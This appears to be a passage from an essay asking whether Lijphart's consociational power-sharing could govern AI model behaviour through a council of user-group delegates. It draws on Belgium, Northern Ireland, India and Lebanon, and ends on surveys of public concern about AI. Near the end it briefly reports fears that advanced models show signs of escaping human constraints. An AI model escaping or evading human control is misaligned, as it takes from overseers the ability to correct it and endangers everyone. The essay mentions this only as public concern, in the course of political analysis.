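The absence of a majority segment is **favourable** for a worldwide model. No religion, first language or country includes most of humanity, and no country accounted for close to half of Claude's use. This rating would change if one dispute, such as religion against secularism, dominated all others and split users into two camps.

The result is **mixed** for the condition that segments be similar in size. The four largest religious categories are reasonably balanced, at about 15 to 29 per cent each, but the others are tiny. Countries and languages differ far more in size. The result is also **mixed** for the condition that there be few segments, because a developer could reduce the number to four or five only by combining people who may have little in common or by leaving small groups without a veto.

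The condition of socio-economic equality is **unfavourable** because access, quality and spending all differ widely between rich and poor users, and a developer that depends on paying customers has a reason to let those differences affect its decisions. Of Lijphart's two chief conditions, the absence of a majority is therefore favourable among AI users, but equality is not.

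## Are there leaders who could bargain for the groups and carry their followers?

Some of the groups that use AI models have recognisable leaders, and a few of these have met developers or signed statements with them, but hardly any could commit their followers to a bargain about a model's behaviour. Power-sharing requires leaders who can both bargain and carry their followers, because a concession does little for the other side if the leader's followers reject it. Two of Lijphart's favourable conditions, a tradition of accommodation and a small population, are supposed to make leaders' work easier. AI users largely lack both, although India's experience suggests that a huge population does not rule out power-sharing.

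### What the theory asks of leaders

In *Consociational Democracy*, Lijphart defined the system as "government by elite cartel" and set four requirements for the elites, the leaders who bargain for the groups. They must be able to accommodate their groups' rival demands, which requires being able to work with the leaders of the other groups. They will make that effort only if they are committed to holding the political system together, and this commitment depends on their understanding the danger of fragmentation.

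On the imaginary segment council, secular and Muslim delegates who disagreed about same-sex relationships would have to find wording both could accept. Each side would have to care more about keeping the council going than about winning this dispute. It is not obvious why they would, since if the council broke up, the developer would go back to writing the document alone, which some delegates might prefer to a compromise.

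All four requirements concern leaders' abilities and attitudes, but leaders also need followers. Bishara (2018) objects in *On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy* that the theory never specifies how leaders come to an understanding or what keeps it in place. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, political scientists who study Northern Ireland, explicitly require an "elite-dominated political culture", in which the members of each segment largely defer to their leaders.

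Schneckener describes two ways for leaders to win support. In Belgium, the heads of the main parties and large interest groups could negotiate pacts behind closed doors and carry them out together because their followers gave them plenty of freedom. Leaders in South Tyrol had much less. The German-speakers' party had to put the 1969 settlement to its own delegates, who narrowly accepted it. The settlement still succeeded, so followers need not be docile if their leaders can persuade them. Schneckener thinks leaders must present themselves as winners and show no doubts about the agreement.

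That advice is difficult to follow when each side can hear what the other's delegates say. If the Muslim delegates tell their users that they have defeated a secular proposal, secular users will hear that their own delegates lost. Package deals help because each side can claim a different part of the bargain as a victory.

### How Faulkner lost his party

Northern Ireland's first power-sharing government fell when one side's leader could not carry his followers. The British government ended Protestant majority rule in 1972. It wanted a new regional government that included Catholics and held elections under proportional rules. In late 1973 Brian Faulkner, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, the largest Protestant party, negotiated with the Catholic SDLP and the Alliance Party, a small party with members from both communities. In the Sunningdale Agreement, they settled on a joint government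 and a Council of Ireland linking the province with the Irish Republic.

Most delegates of Faulkner's own party refused to follow him. He resigned as party leader but remained head of the new government, even though his party no longer supported him. Protestant paramilitary groups and Irish nationalists also opposed the agreement. In May 1974 the Ulster Workers' Council called a general strike of Protestant workers. The Unionist ministers stepped down, and the government collapsed after about five months in office.

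Faulkner had shown that he could work across the division, as leaders must according to the 1969 article. But he had little chance of presenting himself as a winner. Many Unionists thought the British and Irish governments had dictated the agreement, and the Council of Ireland met a longstanding SDLP demand. According to Schneckener, the Unionist party had also lost its dominant position among Protestants and split, and the breakaway parties put moderates under enormous pressure. The political wings of the paramilitary groups had not taken part in the talks, so they had no stake in the outcome.

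We can't tell which of these problems was decisive. A more deferential party might have accepted Sunningdale, or the same party might have accepted an agreement without the Council of Ireland. A leader needs more deference from followers when the bargain is more unpopular.

The 1998 settlement gave followers a more direct role. The talks included the political wings of the IRA (Sinn Féin) and of Protestant paramilitary groups. The government posted the text of the agreement to every household. The main Unionist party and the SDLP campaigned for it together, and 71 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum. Unionists could still oppose the agreement, but they could not easily say that a few leaders had made it without asking voters.

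### Rivals who promise more

Faulkner's trouble may be general. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, argues that moderate politicians may be afraid to ally with politicians from another ethnic group because rivals in their own group will accuse them of selling out. Political scientists call this outbidding. The rival promises followers a better deal than the leader got, without having to prove that the other side would have agreed to it.

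Suppose the council's Christian delegates agree that the model must help a gay user in distress without moral comment, and the secular delegates drop their proposal on same-sex relationships in return. A Christian campaigner could then tell users that the Christian delegates had silenced the model on a matter of faith and that he would have refused. He could leave out the proposal that the secular side dropped, while the Christian delegates would have the harder task of explaining the whole trade.

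The rival may also come from inside a group's organisations. Daalder notes that secondary leaders may have every incentive to stir up hostility to the other side in order to turn sections of their own group against its top leaders. The historian Val Lorwin once called such people *Lumpenelites*. In a church, one might be a popular preacher who disagrees with his bishops.

Northern Ireland after 1998 gives Horowitz's argument some support. The moderate parties that had made the agreement lost their lead to more hardline ones on both sides. But those hardline parties, the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin, formed a joint government in 2007. Horowitz counts the province among the countries stuck in stalemate, though in a fairly mild form. Outbidding there replaced the leaders and made agreement harder, but it did not bring back majority rule.

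Leaders can refuse to compromise even when they have few rivals within their own group. This happened in Cyprus, where each community voted almost as a bloc for one national front, leaving little room for an internal opposition. Schneckener is unsure whether the leaders were unwilling to compromise or afraid of losing power within their own communities. He also warns that if each group has many small parties, no leader can form a stable coalition. He thinks it is best for each group to have a few parties, which would not be the case in a council that gave each segment a single official leadership.

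Horowitz instead favours making politicians depend on votes from outside their own group. Before Malaysia became independent in 1957, its leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to beat a rival Malay party, so it formed a lasting coalition with Chinese and Indian parties. Nigeria requires a winning presidential candidate to have support spread across two-thirds of its states. Such rules reward moderation because a candidate who insults the other group loses its votes.

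A developer could try this by letting all users vote for all the delegates, with extra weight for votes from a delegate's own group. A Muslim candidate would then gain from being acceptable to Hindus. But some Muslims would say that Hindus had chosen the Muslims' representative, and that complaint would be more plausible the more weight outsiders' votes carried. Horowitz admits that his remedy can also weaken over time. In Malaysia, the Malay partner gradually had constituency boundaries redrawn in favour of Malay voters, and the Chinese partner lost much of its influence.

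### The case for expecting leaders to agree

Lijphart answers doubts about leaders by arguing that they have often chosen power-sharing. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, Lijphart (1998) lists eleven such decisions on five continents, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. Leaders made most of them under great tension, with violence threatening or already under way. They nearly always worked out the same four institutions without knowing of earlier examples. The Colombian politicians who agreed to share power in 1958 knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917. Because the times and places differ so widely, Lijphart rules out culture and social structure as explanations. He concludes that power-sharing was the most rational choice for leaders facing civil strife.

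It is impressive that leaders have invented power-sharing repeatedly, but a list of countries that adopted it cannot show how often leaders in similar danger rejected it. In Horowitz's count, most countries with serious ethnic conflict never adopted it. Of the roughly 20 that did, only nine kept it for more than five years, and he thinks between four and six achieved a reasonable degree of lasting power-sharing. His count is generous, since a country needed only one power-sharing device to qualify.

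Cyprus, one of Lijphart's eleven cases, is also a doubtful example of leaders choosing for themselves. Britain, Greece and Turkey settled its 1960 constitution among themselves, and Schneckener says the two Cypriot communities participated only partially and indirectly in the negotiations.

Horowitz explains why a rational leader may refuse to share power. A majority usually accepts power-sharing only while it is weak. Leaders on both sides often think they can foresee which rules will favour them, and they may also have an attractive alternative, such as a return to armed rebellion. Lijphart's argument can still hold, but only if the danger is great enough to outweigh these obstacles.

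Leaders in a dispute over AI norms have alternatives far less harmful than civil war. A church that dislikes a model's answers can criticise them in public, lobby a government or recommend another product. So Lijphart's reasoning gives little reason to expect these leaders to choose a segment council, even if it correctly explains the eleven cases.

### Habits of compromise

Leaders with a tradition of accommodation should depend less on an immediate danger to make them cooperate, because they already know that compromise is possible. Daalder, whose criticism led Lijphart to add this condition, traces the Dutch tradition to the Republic of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. It was a loose confederation without a central executive, so its leaders had to bargain within city councils, among cities and among provinces to get anything done. When Catholics, Calvinists and socialists later organised,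 the established leaders were already good at making room for newcomers. In Switzerland, merchant families in the cities and old practices of adjustment between regions and religions had a similar effect.

In these cases people bargained repeatedly over things they needed, such as trade and defence, long before theorists recommended it. A council's founders could not reproduce that history quickly. But some traditions of cooperation are much shorter. In South Tyrol, the main German-speaking party had governed the province in coalition with Italian Christian Democrats before the 1969 settlement. Schneckener suggests that the failed Northern Irish government of 1973–74 became a positive symbol because it showed that Protestants and Catholics could govern together.

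Traditions can also lose their force. Bosnia's communities had lived together fairly peacefully in Yugoslavia, but four years of war made it very hard for their leaders to build on that experience. Schneckener says that earlier compromises may ease tensions but do not guarantee understanding between later generations. People have to remember the compromises as something the groups achieved together.

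Religious leaders have some practice in working together. In 1993 representatives of many faiths signed a declaration of shared ethical principles at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago. Such declarations build personal contacts, but they mostly record what the signatories already believe. A council would need delegates with experience of making concessions, as each of the Dutch leaders did in 1917. Interfaith bodies also don't give bargaining practice to people without a religion, who are the largest group on the imaginary council.

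### Does size matter? The case of India

A small population is supposed to help because leaders know one another and have fewer decisions to make. Knappskog attributes this lighter decision load to simpler politics and fewer foreign commitments. A heavy load makes power-sharing harder because several leaders take longer to reach agreement than to take a vote.

Daalder was not convinced that this was a law about small states. He wanted researchers to study small states that had handled their foreign affairs badly, and to ask whether large states have to be so active abroad or choose to be. If large states partly choose this load, they could reduce it.

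India is the obvious test because of its size. The Netherlands had fewer than seven million people when its leaders reached their settlement in 1917, while India had about 360 million in its 1951 census. For decades Lijphart did not count India as a case of power-sharing. In 1996 he acknowledged that this had made India the theory's one major deviant case, a deeply divided society that had stayed democratic under what looked like majority rule, and that its size made the exception especially damaging.

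Lijphart then reclassified India as consociational. On closer examination, he said, it had all four institutions of power-sharing and was thoroughly consociational in its first two decades. The Congress party governed almost without a break in those years, and its cabinets included ministers from all the main religious, linguistic and regional groups. He thought some elements of power-sharing weakened from the late 1960s, when ordinary people became more politically active, and that hostility and violence between groups increased, as the theory would predict.

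Other scholars disputed nearly every part of this. Adeney and Swenden (2019) collect their objections in *Power Sharing in the World's Largest Democracy*. The minority ministers were Congress politicians with no independent authority over their communities. Ian Lustick called them "token, not representative", and Steven Wilkinson added that they were far from positions of real power. Wilkinson also found that under Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, members of the lowest castes and tribal groups held only a tenth of the senior posts their quota promised. Many states banned the slaughter of cows, which suggests that Muslims had no effective veto.

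Wilkinson also argued, contrary to Lijphart, that India became more consociational after Nehru. From 1989 no party could win a majority in parliament, so regional parties joined national coalitions and could demand something in return. These parties had their own voters and could leave a government, so they resemble the leaders in Lijphart's theory much more than a minister chosen by the prime minister does.

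Adeney and Swenden measure separate elements of consociationalism in India over time, rather than classing the country as consociational or not. They found that Hindus, about 80 per cent of the population, have held more than 90 per cent of the places in recent cabinets. Muslims have been the most under-represented group in cabinets since the 1990s. Much of India's power-sharing rested on custom, so when the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party won a parliamentary majority of its own in 2014, the constitution did not oblige the new government to continue those customs.

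Both readings weaken the claim that a country must be small. If Lijphart is right, power-sharing worked for two decades among hundreds of millions of people. India is weaker evidence about power-sharing if his critics are right, but it is still evidence that a very large divided society can remain democratic with only some elements of power-sharing. India's states also run many of their own affairs, so the national cabinet need not settle every local dispute.

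Lijphart's account suggests that the system declined because followers became harder to lead, rather than because of the size of the population. The population was already enormous when, in his view, the system worked best.

### Who could speak for AI users?

A council would need people whom users already regard as their leaders. Religious bodies come closest to providing them. The Catholic Church has a hierarchy and a recognised head, while Sunni Muslims and Hindus have many respected authorities but nobody who can commit them all. People without a religion would be the largest group on the imaginary council but would have the weakest leadership, because most of them have never joined the humanist associations that exist for them.

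Even a strong hierarchy has limited influence over its members' views on AI norms. A Catholic may follow her bishop on prayer but not on contraception, and we have no reason to assume she would follow him on what an AI model should say about either.

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions joined in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories endorsed six principles, among them transparency, inclusion and impartiality. The religious leaders evidently could work across their divisions, as Lijphart's 1969 article requires. But the principles are too general to settle what a model should say about abortion, and the Call gives its religious signatories no power over any company's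 rules.

Anthropic has consulted religious people more directly about its model's behaviour. When it published its constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from outside experts and expected to consult people in fields including law, philosophy and theology on later versions. That spring, according to the Washington Post, it invited about fifteen Catholic and Protestant leaders to its headquarters for two days of talks. These leaders may well influence the company's thinking. But a developer that picks its own Christian advisers is in much the same position as Nehru was when he picked his Muslim ministers, because the advisers can tell it what many Christians believe but cannot promise that Christians will accept the result.

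Unions have clearer authority, because members elect their officers and often vote on agreements. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, announced a partnership with Microsoft. The company agreed to share information about AI with labour leaders and to bring workers' views into the technology's development, and the two sides agreed to cooperate on policies for training workers. The partnership gave unions a channel to a developer, but it concerned work, where members expect a union to act for them. A union that bargained over a model's answers on religion would soon divide its members.

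Some developers have worked with particular groups of users to improve a product. In 2023 OpenAI worked with the Icelandic government, and Icelandic volunteers rated the answers of its model GPT-4 to improve its Icelandic. There was little to bargain over, since this improvement left nobody worse off.

In 2023 OpenAI tested image descriptions with users of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Many testers wanted the model to describe people's faces, as a sighted friend could, but OpenAI worried about privacy and about the model identifying strangers, and at one stage it restricted such answers. The testers had a shared interest and explained it well, while the people whose privacy was at stake took no part in the discussion. A council might have brought in both sides, but no organisation leads the second, which included everyone who might appear in a photograph.

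None of these dealings required a developer to get a group's consent before changing a rule. They also did not test whether leaders could keep their followers' support, because no leader had to defend a painful concession.

Users without leaders have sometimes got a developer to change a decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested online, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. A delegate who had agreed to the removal in exchange for something else could not have held these users to the deal. Protests like this one form and fade too quickly to produce stable leaders, but they could easily upset a bargain that stable leaders had made.

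### Would users know what their leaders had agreed?

Dutch Catholics could read about their leaders' compromises in a Catholic newspaper, which usually explained why the compromises were necessary. AI users have no equivalent, and a behaviour document is a poor way to inform them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, has more than 20,000 words, so even someone who had read the previous version could easily miss a single changed sentence.

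Most users would therefore probably never hear of a bargain struck for them. This might make a delegate's job easier, since people don't resist concessions they don't know about. But it is less reliable than deference, because deferential followers accept a concession even after they learn of it. Users who haven't heard of the bargain may first learn of it from a screenshot of an offensive answer, posted by someone who wants to replace the delegate.

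The developer could announce each agreement inside the product, with a short account of what each side won and gave up. It could also ask the members of each group to approve major changes, as voters in Northern Ireland did in 1998. But turnout might be tiny. If 2 per cent of Hindu users voted, a campaign that mobilised another 2 per cent could reverse the result, so the delegates would learn very little from the vote about what the rest would accept.

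More openness would also make bargaining harder. Belgian leaders negotiated in private partly so they could try out concessions without defending each one. A council could keep its discussions private and publish only the final agreement and the reasons for it. But users would then have to trust delegates they had not watched negotiate, and few users would have known them beforehand.

In the typology that Butenschøn reproduces, Lijphart used the term depoliticised democracy for cooperation among leaders whose followers are not deeply divided. He thought it less stable than consociational democracy, because young people and intellectuals would feel alienated from a bureaucratic system of bargains among established leaders. AI users do not form lasting segments, so a council could end up closer to this type than to the Netherlands of 1917. Users might resent it as another committee that decides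 things without them.

### A document that changes faster than a council can bargain

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and released five dated revisions during 2025, in February, April, September, October and December. The shortest gap between revisions was about six weeks. If a single objection could suspend a change for a month, as in the Belgian pattern, the suspension would take up most of that gap.

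Belgium revised its constitution in four major rounds between 1970 and 1993 as it divided powers between its language groups. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developer, because many edits to a behaviour document clarify wording or add examples, and a parliament passes ordinary laws much more often than it amends a constitution. The council's workload would depend on how many edits were contentious.

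Suppose each contentious change takes two months of bargaining and consultation, and the council can work on three at once, so it can settle 18 a year. Five revisions a year with ten contentious changes each would bring it 50, nearly three times its capacity. The council would have to let most of them through unexamined, delay the document or hire staff to do the bargaining. The staff might know one another well and compromise easily, but users would be even less likely to see them as leaders.

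A council could reduce its workload by approving general principles and leaving examples to the developer. This would work for many technical matters, but on contentious subjects the real decision is often how to handle the examples. Delegates might all accept that a model should be "respectful" of religion but disagree completely about whether it may write a joke about a prophet.

Some corrections cannot wait for bargaining. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. A council would need to allow such emergency changes, perhaps on condition that they expire after two months unless the delegates approve them. Reviewing these changes would add to the council's workload.

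Leaders in Lijphart's small countries knew one another and had a lighter load of decisions. The council could reproduce the first advantage, since twenty delegates who met regularly would get to know one another whether they represented a million users or a billion. But their load would depend on the variety of things people ask a model and how quickly developers change it, and knowing one another would not reduce either.

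### Rating cooperation, tradition and size

The evidence for elite cooperation is **mixed**, because a developer could find leaders willing to bargain much more easily than leaders whom users would follow. Religious and union leaders have been willing to meet developers, and leaders of different religions have signed common principles. But people without a religion have no comparable leaders, and no leader has shown that users would accept an unwelcome compromise about a model's behaviour.

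The rating for a tradition of accommodation is **unfavourable**. Developers have published behaviour documents only since 2023, and interfaith declarations have given religious leaders little practice in trading concessions. South Tyrol's experience suggests that a few years of working together can help, so the rating could improve if groups began with smaller joint decisions.

Population size is **unfavourable** as well. A widely used model has as many users as a very large country has people, and the model's rules change often. India is a reason to doubt that size rules out power-sharing, but India eased the burden on its central government by leaving many decisions to its states. A council could do the same only for rules that can differ between users.

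## Is there a shared loyalty or a common threat to hold the groups together?

AI users share few loyalties that would give them a reason to keep a segment council going. Many worry about AI, but about different things, and some fear another country's AI more than AI in general. Lijphart ranks neither overarching loyalties nor external threats among his top two conditions, but they could matter a lot to a council whose members have no territory, history or parliament in common.

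### How loyalty moderates a quarrel

An overarching loyalty is an attachment to the whole that members of different segments share, such as Flemings' and Walloons' attachment to Belgium. It gives them more to lose from a breakdown, though it doesn't settle their disputes. Leaders will therefore accept a worse bargain to avoid a breakdown, and followers are more likely to forgive them for it.

Suppose the Muslim delegates on the imaginary council dislike a compromise on same-sex relationships and rate its harm to their users at 3 points. They could veto it, but that might break up the council. If they value the council at 10 points, they should accept the compromise when they think the risk of a break-up is above 30 per cent. If they value it at 4 points, they should accept only when they think the risk is above 75 per cent. If they value it at less than 3 points, they should veto whatever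 the risk. Loyalty to the council therefore moderates leaders only if they also think it is in danger, because leaders who are sure it would survive a veto can value it highly and still veto.

Pappalardo, in Knappskog's summary, saw no direct causal link between national feeling and the settlement of conflicts. Belgian history gives him some support. Schneckener regards respect for the Crown as a bond between the language communities, but in 1950 they quarrelled over whether King Leopold III should resume his reign. He had surrendered to the German army in 1940 and stayed in the occupied country. In a referendum on his return, 58 per cent of voters supported him, with 72 per cent in favour in Flanders but only 42 per cent in Wallonia. When he came back, strikes spread through Wallonia, and within weeks he handed his powers to his son.

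### Belgian loyalty since 1995

In the 1995 polls, 51.9 per cent of Flemings and 65.1 per cent of Walloons identified first with Belgium, while 24.7 per cent of Flemings and 18 per cent of Walloons put their region first. Very few people rejected Belgian identity altogether, since only 3.6 per cent of Flemings felt exclusively Flemish and 1.9 per cent of Walloons exclusively Walloon.

These figures had hardly changed by 2014, when 50 per cent of Flemings and 65 per cent of Walloons identified first as Belgian, according to a university study reported in The Brussels Times' *Belgians still love Belgium*. The Flemish figure was five points higher than in 1991. The study also found that the feeling of being Belgian was weaker among the Flemish elite than among the Flemish population, which is a problem because the elite does the bargaining.

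Election results suggest a weaker loyalty, but in 2019 many people evidently voted for Flemish separatist parties for reasons other than separatism. Two Flemish nationalist parties, the N-VA and Vlaams Belang, together won more than 40 per cent of the Flemish vote that year, and the N-VA's leader called this a demand for a much looser Belgium. *Stemgedrag, identiteit, autonomie, solidariteit en interregionaal contact*, a Dutch-language study of the election by Reuchamps, De Winter and colleagues, found little support for his reading. Only 3.2 per cent of Vlaams Belang's voters named reform of the state as the most important issue, while 53 per cent named immigration. State reform ranked ninth of ten policy areas for Vlaams Belang's voters and sixth for the N-VA's.

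Still, a sizeable minority of Flemings want to leave Belgium. Brussels Signal's *Poll reveals 40 per cent of Flemish want Belgian break up* (2024) describes an online survey of 1.1 million participants, in which 40 per cent wanted Flanders to become independent over time and just over 50 per cent did not. Nearly 47 per cent wanted the regions to have more powers. Online surveys can attract people with an unusually strong interest in politics, so even a survey this large may not represent the Flemish public. In 2025 the N-VA's leader, Bart De Wever, became the first Belgian prime minister openly committed to Flemish independence, and he took office in a coalition with French-speaking parties.

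Belgium has therefore shared power for decades with only about half of its larger community putting the country first. That is encouraging for other arrangements where loyalty to the whole is modest, but Belgians also share Brussels, which neither side wants to lose. Knappskog cites André Leton and André Miroir, who argue that Belgium will survive as long as Brussels lies in the middle. If Flanders left, it could not easily take this mostly French-speaking city with it.

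AI users do not depend on a shared model in the way that a country's groups can depend on a shared capital city. A dissatisfied group could move to a competitor or adapt one of the many models that anyone can download, though it might lose some quality and convenience.

### What could AI users be loyal to?

Humanity is the only group that includes every user. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll for the BBC World Service, 51 per cent of respondents across 18 countries said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. The figure was 73 per cent in Nigeria and 71 per cent in China, but 30 per cent in Germany and 24 per cent in Russia.

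The overall figure is similar to the Flemish one but harder to interpret. Belgians who put Belgium first are naming a state that taxes them and that they could lose. "Global citizen" may mean sympathy for refugees to one person and a wish to work abroad to another, and people can agree with the description without giving anything up.

An experiment gives better evidence that identifying with the world can affect behaviour. For *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), Buchan, Brewer and colleagues gave people in six countries, including Iran and the United States, tokens worth money. Each person could keep a token or put it in a local fund or a world fund. The experimenters doubled the local fund and divided it among four people from the same area. They tripled the world fund and divided it among twelve people from different countries.

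A token was worth 1 to someone who kept it, but returned 0.5 to someone who gave it to the local fund and 0.25 to someone who gave it to the world fund. But if all twelve people put everything in the world fund, each got back 3 for every token they gave. People who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the world fund, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person expected others to give.

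That effect is real, but the world fund needed only money. A council would ask Christian or secular users to accept answers about sex or death that they think are wrong. These users could also feel deeply attached to humanity without caring whether the council survived. A Fleming who feels Belgian has a reason to keep Belgium together, but humanity would continue to exist if an AI company abolished its council. Delegates would first have to persuade people that the council did something important for humanity.

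The other possible loyalties cover fewer people or bind them less tightly:

- **Country.** National feeling could help if all of a model's users lived in one country. For a worldwide model, it adds another division, especially if some users see the developer as an instrument of a foreign government.
- **Profession.** Doctors in Tehran and Chicago share ideas about confidentiality, so they might agree on how a model should handle patients' records. But that gives them no reason to compromise over what it says about God, and users without a profession would have no share in the bond.
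- **Product.** The users who got GPT-4o restored in 2025 were strongly attached to a product, but they were attached to one version of it. This kind of loyalty can make people resist the very changes that a council negotiates.

Attachment to a product may be stronger and more useful when people help to make it. Wikipedia's volunteers disagree about politics and religion but share a commitment to the encyclopedia and its rule of neutrality. That commitment did not stop many Spanish-language volunteers from leaving in 2002 to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Most AI users make no comparable contribution to a model and would find it easier to leave.

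### When a threat unites and when it divides

A threat meets Lijphart's condition only if it comes from outside and every segment sees it as a common danger. In the First World War, Switzerland was surrounded by countries at war, but many German-speaking Swiss sympathised with Germany and many French-speaking Swiss with France, so the war deepened the division between them. In the Second World War, most people in both communities feared a Nazi victory, and in 1943 the Social Democrats gained their first seat in the federal cabinet.

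Lijphart observed in *Consociational Democracy* that cartels of leaders formed or grew much stronger during international crises, particularly the two world wars. Austria fits this pattern, since its two largest parties governed together throughout the ten years that four foreign powers occupied the country. Belgium fits less well. Knappskog says the German invasions may have united some Belgians but also sharpened the conflict between the language communities, because French-speakers thought the Flemish movement was open to cooperating with the occupiers.

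The number of people in a country who feel threatened therefore doesn't show whether its groups share the threat. The Brussels Times' *'High level of mistrust'* reports a survey in which half of Belgians saw the United States as an adversary and 10 per cent saw it as an ally. Flemings are about 60 per cent of the population, so the first figure could mean that half of each community saw an adversary, or that a third of Flemings and three-quarters of French-speakers did. Only the first case would clearly be a common threat.

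### Why outside powers divided Lebanon

In Lebanon's unwritten National Pact of 1943, Christian leaders gave up the protection of France, and Muslim leaders gave up the hope of joining a larger Arab state. The journalist Georges Naccache later remarked that two negations do not make a nation. The leaders had agreed which outside loyalties to renounce but had not created a strong loyalty to replace them.

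The renunciation did not last. In 1958 the Christian president, Camille Chamoun, called in American troops, while many of his Muslim opponents looked to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. After the civil war began in 1975, Syria first intervened on the side of Christian militias and later fought some of them, while Israel armed others and invaded in 1982. Nearly every group had a foreign supporter at some point, usually one that another group considered an enemy.

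According to the political scientist Hrair Dekmejian, quoted in *The Relative Success of Consociational Institutions in Deeply Divided Societies* (Bernadaux, 2020), Lebanese politicians who lost within the cartel of leaders tried to widen the conflict and attract foreign help. This undermined bargaining, because a leader with a powerful foreign ally can refuse a compromise he would otherwise have to accept. Cyprus had a similar problem, because Turkish Cypriots looked to Turkey for protection, and Turkey was the country Greek Cypriots feared most.

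The small democracies of western Europe had a far easier time after 1945. Dekmejian notes that they developed in a stable region, partly under American military protection and largely free of outside interference. The Soviet Union threatened them, but it did not back Dutch Catholics against Dutch Protestants. Their success may therefore owe as much to rival groups having no foreign patrons as to a common threat.

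### Outside pressure that helps

Outsiders can also make power-sharing more likely. Bernadaux compares Northern Ireland after its 1998 agreement with Lebanon after the Ta'if Agreement of 1989. The Ta'if Agreement helped end Lebanon's civil war and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament. Neither place had a solid religious majority, and outsiders did much to shape both settlements. Northern Ireland then became fairly stable, but Lebanon suffered assassinations, sectarian fighting and repeated collapses of government.

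Bernadaux attributes much of this difference to the outsiders. Britain threatened to govern Northern Ireland directly if the parties broke their commitments. The American politician George Mitchell mediated, a joint body monitored the paramilitary groups, and the European Union paid for projects that brought the communities together. In Lebanon, Syria used the settlement to maintain its dominance. The small Alawite community, for example, received two seats largely because of its links to Syria's rulers. The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah and the rivalry between Saudi Arabia and Iran further strained relations between Lebanese groups.

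The comparison between Lebanon and Northern Ireland counts against Lijphart's threat condition. Lebanon faced serious external dangers and did badly, while Northern Ireland faced no real external danger and did better, although its government has been suspended for years at a time. But two cases aren't enough to isolate one cause, and these two also differed in design. Lebanon reserved offices and seats for particular religions, which made it slow to adapt as its population changed, and Northern Ireland did not. The comparison also risks being circular if outside influence is called positive because the arrangement survived.

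Michael Kerr, a historian who studied the same two places, proposes a more exact condition than outside goodwill, which is that outside pressure must give leaders enough incentive to accept power-sharing and keep supporting it. This condition helps specify the external dimension that *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance* adds to Lijphart's account. The Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985 shows how such pressure can work. It gave the Irish government a say in Northern Ireland's affairs, which Unionists hated. That say would shrink if local parties agreed to govern together, so Unionists had a stronger reason to share power.

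Delegates on a segment council would lose little by refusing to agree, but outsiders could change that. Large customers might refuse to buy a model unless its main user groups had agreed to its rules. A delegate who blocked everything would then put the product at risk.

Governments could also become patrons of particular groups. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order criticised models that put "diversity, equity and inclusion" ahead of accuracy. An American conservative who lost a vote on the council could appeal to a president who took that view, and a secular European could appeal to the European Union. Each would then have less reason to bargain with the other, as in Lebanon.

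### Is AI itself a common threat?

Concern about AI is widespread. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were.

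In the United States, concern about AI crosses party lines. Pew found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the statement, published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed superhuman AI either altogether or until it is proved safe. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

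Chinese public opinion looks different, though it is harder to measure, and Pew did not survey China. Edelman, a public relations company, found in its 2025 survey that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. But some official Chinese writing now expresses much more concern about AI. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

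A model that escaped human control would endanger Christians, Muslims, Hindus and secular people alike. It comes closer to a common threat than almost anything else in this dispute, but three things weaken its unifying effect.

The surveys mostly measure something broader than fear of losing control. One person may worry about her job, another about fake videos and a third about what a chatbot tells his children. All three can give Pew the same answer without recognising a common threat. Many people who worry about AI also like using it, whereas an invading army does not usually benefit the people it threatens.

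People also need to believe that cooperation reduces the danger. Dutch or Swiss leaders could tell their followers that a divided country would be easier to conquer. A delegate would have to explain why a compromise about same-sex relationships makes it less likely that a model escapes control. The connection is plausible for rules on shutdown or biological weapons, but delegates would probably agree on most of those anyway. On religion and sex, a shared fear could help only indirectly, if leaders made concessions to save a council they thought was protecting everyone from something worse.

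The greatest difficulty is that one country's AI can threaten another. The American government's AI plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance. If American and Chinese officials both believe that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, they have a reason to slow down together. But each side may also believe that falling behind would leave it at the other's mercy, which would give both a reason to hurry. The Qiushi essay shows that a serious fear has reached an important Chinese publication, but it doesn't show that China and the United States see the danger in the same way.

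Pew's figures suggest that ordinary people's trust also depends on who is regulating AI. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 53 per cent trusted the European Union. Only 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent China. A Belgian who sees the United States as an adversary may feel threatened by a model because it is American, while an American may see the same model as protection against China.

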